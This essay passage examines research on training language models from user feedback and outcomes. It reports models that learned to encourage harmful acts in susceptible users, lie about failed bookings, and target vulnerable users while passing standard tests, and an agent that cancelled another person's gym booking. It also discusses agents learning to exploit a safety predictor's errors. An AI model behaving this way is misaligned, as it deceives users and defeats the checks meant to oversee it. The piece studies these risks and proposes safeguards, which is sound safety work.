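Researchers already knew that language models were sycophantic, but not how much of this came from reinforcement learning and how much from imitating human text. Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained it towards the conversations that the simulated users rated best and away from those rated worst.

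Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the errors.

A third setting comes closest to a forecast that influences events. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided whether to do it and rated the rest of the conversation. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to produce an outcome because the outcome improved its score.

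The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave sound advice to nearly everyone else. Such targeting earns more approval than treating everyone alike. If 2% of users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% only of sound advice, giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, while giving each group what it approves of earns 100%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

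Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

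The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show how often real feedback would have these effects. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough to produce them, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators.

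A predictor that outputs only a number has fewer ways to manipulate people than a chatbot does. But manipulation by chatbots appeared in conversations of only one or two exchanges. It did not require long-term planning or a badly behaved starting model, and safety training did little to delay it. Blind training would probably not protect a predictor much better, because nothing in fine-tuning on user feedback would reward the predictor for staying honest.

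### Rewards for correct forecasts

Developers also fine-tune language models to forecast real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and relevant headlines, rewarding its forecasts according to how the events turned out. The model was at least as accurate as much larger models of the time, and the researchers estimated that betting on its forecasts would have returned over 10%.

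*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a squared-error reward. The model gathered its own evidence by searching for pages dated before each question's cutoff. Its calibration improved by 30–40%. On 265 test questions its error was 0.254, slightly lower than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the four larger models in the comparison.

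Reinforcement learning normally keeps the influence term, but these questions had already resolved, so the signal was blind, as with any fixed record.

The cutoff dates guard against a different problem, leaked answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which builds training questions from daily news, notes that online searches can reveal the outcomes of past questions. A model that finds answers this way learns to look them up instead of forecasting, but it still can't change what happened.

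Researchers are starting to train predictors on live events. *Future-as-Label* (2026) rewards a model after the events it forecast have resolved. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a continuous stream of new questions and lets them search the web. The training signal is still blind if nobody sees the forecasts until the events resolve and the agents have no other way to affect them. Such training is equivalent to an erasure scheme that hides every training answer. Publishing the forecasts or trading on them before the events resolve lets the forecasts influence the outcomes again.

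How much this matters depends on the algorithm's details. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO, which produces several answers to the same question and rewards each one for beating the group's average. Suppose the group contains forecasts of 0 and 0.25 for the bank, and the newspaper prints one of them at random.

| Printed forecast | Probability of a run | Expected loss of 0 | Expected loss of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
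| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1000 | 0.1125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.1875 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.1750 | 0.1500 |

The honest forecast now scores better on average, whereas an ordinary policy gradient favoured a forecast of 0. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome, so a calmer month improves both scores and gives neither much of an advantage. Hudson's competition between copies works for a similar reason.

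This signal still isn't blind. When the newspaper prints 0, that forecast beats 0.25 only because printing it calmed depositors. Many versions of GRPO also divide each score by the spread within the group, which can distort even a blind signal. With two forecasts, the one closer to the outcome gets the same reward no matter how much closer it is, and 0 is closer in every month without a run.

The simplest safeguard is to keep live forecasts private until the outcomes are known. If customers can't wait, the developer could give them forecasts from an older model whose weights no longer change, and train the new model only on its own unread forecasts. An agent that can post comments or place bets would need restrictions on those actions too.

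### What training for action does to prediction

A model whose final training stage is blind still carries the effects of earlier stages. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of the language models Llama 2 and OLMo before and after RLHF. It measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in a text. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on every kind of text tested, including chat data similar to their own training material. When the researchers trained both versions further on each kind of text, the RLHF versions generally remained worse.

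RLHF made the models' own writing much more predictable. As they wrote, they gave their most likely next word or word fragment an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the original models. When a model answered the same prompt 100 times, the most common ten-word sequence turned up in about 60 of the answers.

Li and colleagues suggest that this predictability is useful for action. A model that writes a long answer has to continue its own text, so it benefits from steering towards text it can continue reliably. A predictor should instead preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. They argue that a model of limited size must trade its ability to act against its ability to predict.

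Their experiments covered only a few models and measured how well those models predicted text, not events. Later forecasting results suggest that reinforcement learning need not make predictions worse. Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. both used it to improve calibration by rewarding forecasts for accuracy, so the reward appears to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning.

Li's results suggest that an engineer should be cautious about turning a chat model back into a predictor. Bengio and colleagues start from random parameters to avoid imitation, but also because their safety guarantees assume that the Predictor learns from data that separate facts from people's claims. Ordinary language models learn from text that mixes the two.

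The bound on dangerous predictors also depends on the share of starting language models that are already dangerous. If that share were one in 1,000 and training could multiply it by 1,000 as in the earlier illustration, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Fine-tuning a language model by their method, as they suggest, could therefore test the method's benefits but would not establish the guarantee for a predictor trained from scratch.

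### Putting a goal around a blind predictor

A developer can build a system that pursues outcomes without changing a predictor's parameters. Suppose software queries the Scientist AI Predictor for the probability of a run after each possible announcement, then publishes the announcement with the lowest risk. In the bank example, it publishes a forecast of 0. Training with the influence term produced the same dishonest forecast, but here all of the Predictor's answers are honest, and one line of ordinary code chooses the announcement. A person with a list of those answers could make the same choice.

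Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built on the Scientist AI design can be an agent even if the Predictor inside it is not, and they do not analyze the safety of such agents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a system in which an external scaffold receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. Before the system installs a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw or interrupt an essential service. Written criteria then determine whether the system installs the patch, asks a person or holds it back.

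LawZero's main argument for this arrangement is that people can inspect the goal just as they can inspect the software's other rules. The argument works well in the bank example, where an auditor can find the line that minimises the risk of a run and add a rule that the announced figure must match its own consequences. The only figure that rule allows is 0.25.

Auditing becomes harder when the software searches through many options. Suppose it considers 1,000 messages to depositors, all of which would leave the risk of a run at 0.20, and the Predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The message with the lowest estimate will appear to have a risk of about 0.135. The software selects that message because the Predictor underestimated its risk, even though the code is clear and the Predictor has no goal. If the software searched for profitable messages and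 used the Predictor to reject harmful ones, it could also end up selecting harmful messages whose risks the Predictor underestimates.

A learned planner could make this worse. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to consult an untrusted AI agent and check its proposals with the Predictor. If a developer also trained that agent on which proposals passed, it might learn to exploit the Predictor's errors. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when their booking model switched from lying to subtler persuasion. Their filter was an ordinary language model, and a more accurate Predictor might do better, but this would need testing against an agent trained to get past it.

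Stating a goal explicitly also leaves open how an agent will pursue it. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian news report about a user who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. Someone could read the user's request without foreseeing this. A Predictor might have forecast the cancellation, but the system would have stopped it only if its written criteria counted the cancellation as a harm.

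Small risks can accumulate too. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a harmful event by 0.05, and a check approves each one because the increase is small. If the effects add up, they raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

Explicit steering is easier to inspect and correct than steering learned in training, especially when people have written down a small set of options. Lu and Bengio propose combining readable goals with limits on what the agent can access, independent checks before important actions, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter. Their paper does not test this combination.

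### Ways of restoring the property

The most direct way to preserve blind training is to freeze the predictor's parameters when that training ends. Developers can then train a separate conversational model on approval without changing the predictor. Li and colleagues suggest a similar division between a model that predicts and one that acts. The conversational model could still misreport a forecast, for example by calling a 40% risk negligible, so the software should show users the original figure.

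Developers already keep old versions of their models, and returning to stored parameters is practical: OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The training signal for that version wasn't blind to the effects of its outputs either, because OpenAI had trained it with other rewards.

If no clean copy exists, a developer can train a new predictor from the fixed record. This requires a full training run and discards everything the old model learned in the later stages, including anything useful. Scientist AI relies on such runs, which Bengio and colleagues specify but do not carry out.

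Repeating the blind training after each later stage would take less compute, but it may not undo what that stage did. In the startup example, an approval weight of 0.30 raises the forecast to 0.37. Removing approval and training by gradient steps on the outcomes of published forecasts then returns it to 0.1. But a weight of 0.31 raises the forecast to 1, and the same training brings it down only to 0.9. The forecast is correct again, but the approval stage has determined which outcome occurs. Training on a record of startups that received no forecasts would remove this effect, bringing the forecast to 0.4 in either case.

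Real networks have many more parameters in which the effects of an earlier training stage could persist. Williams and colleagues' attempt to mix safety data into feedback training is discouraging, although those data rewarded acceptable answers rather than accurate forecasts. Hudson's experiments are more encouraging, because small networks that had learned to manipulate decisions stopped doing so once training no longer rewarded it.

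Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. in effect added a blind training stage to existing language models. Their models became better calibrated, but this doesn't show that blind training removed any steering, because a predictor that would steer its readers could improve just as much on questions that had already resolved. A developer could check by running the earlier test, which varies how strongly readers react, before the approval stage, after it, and again after blind training.
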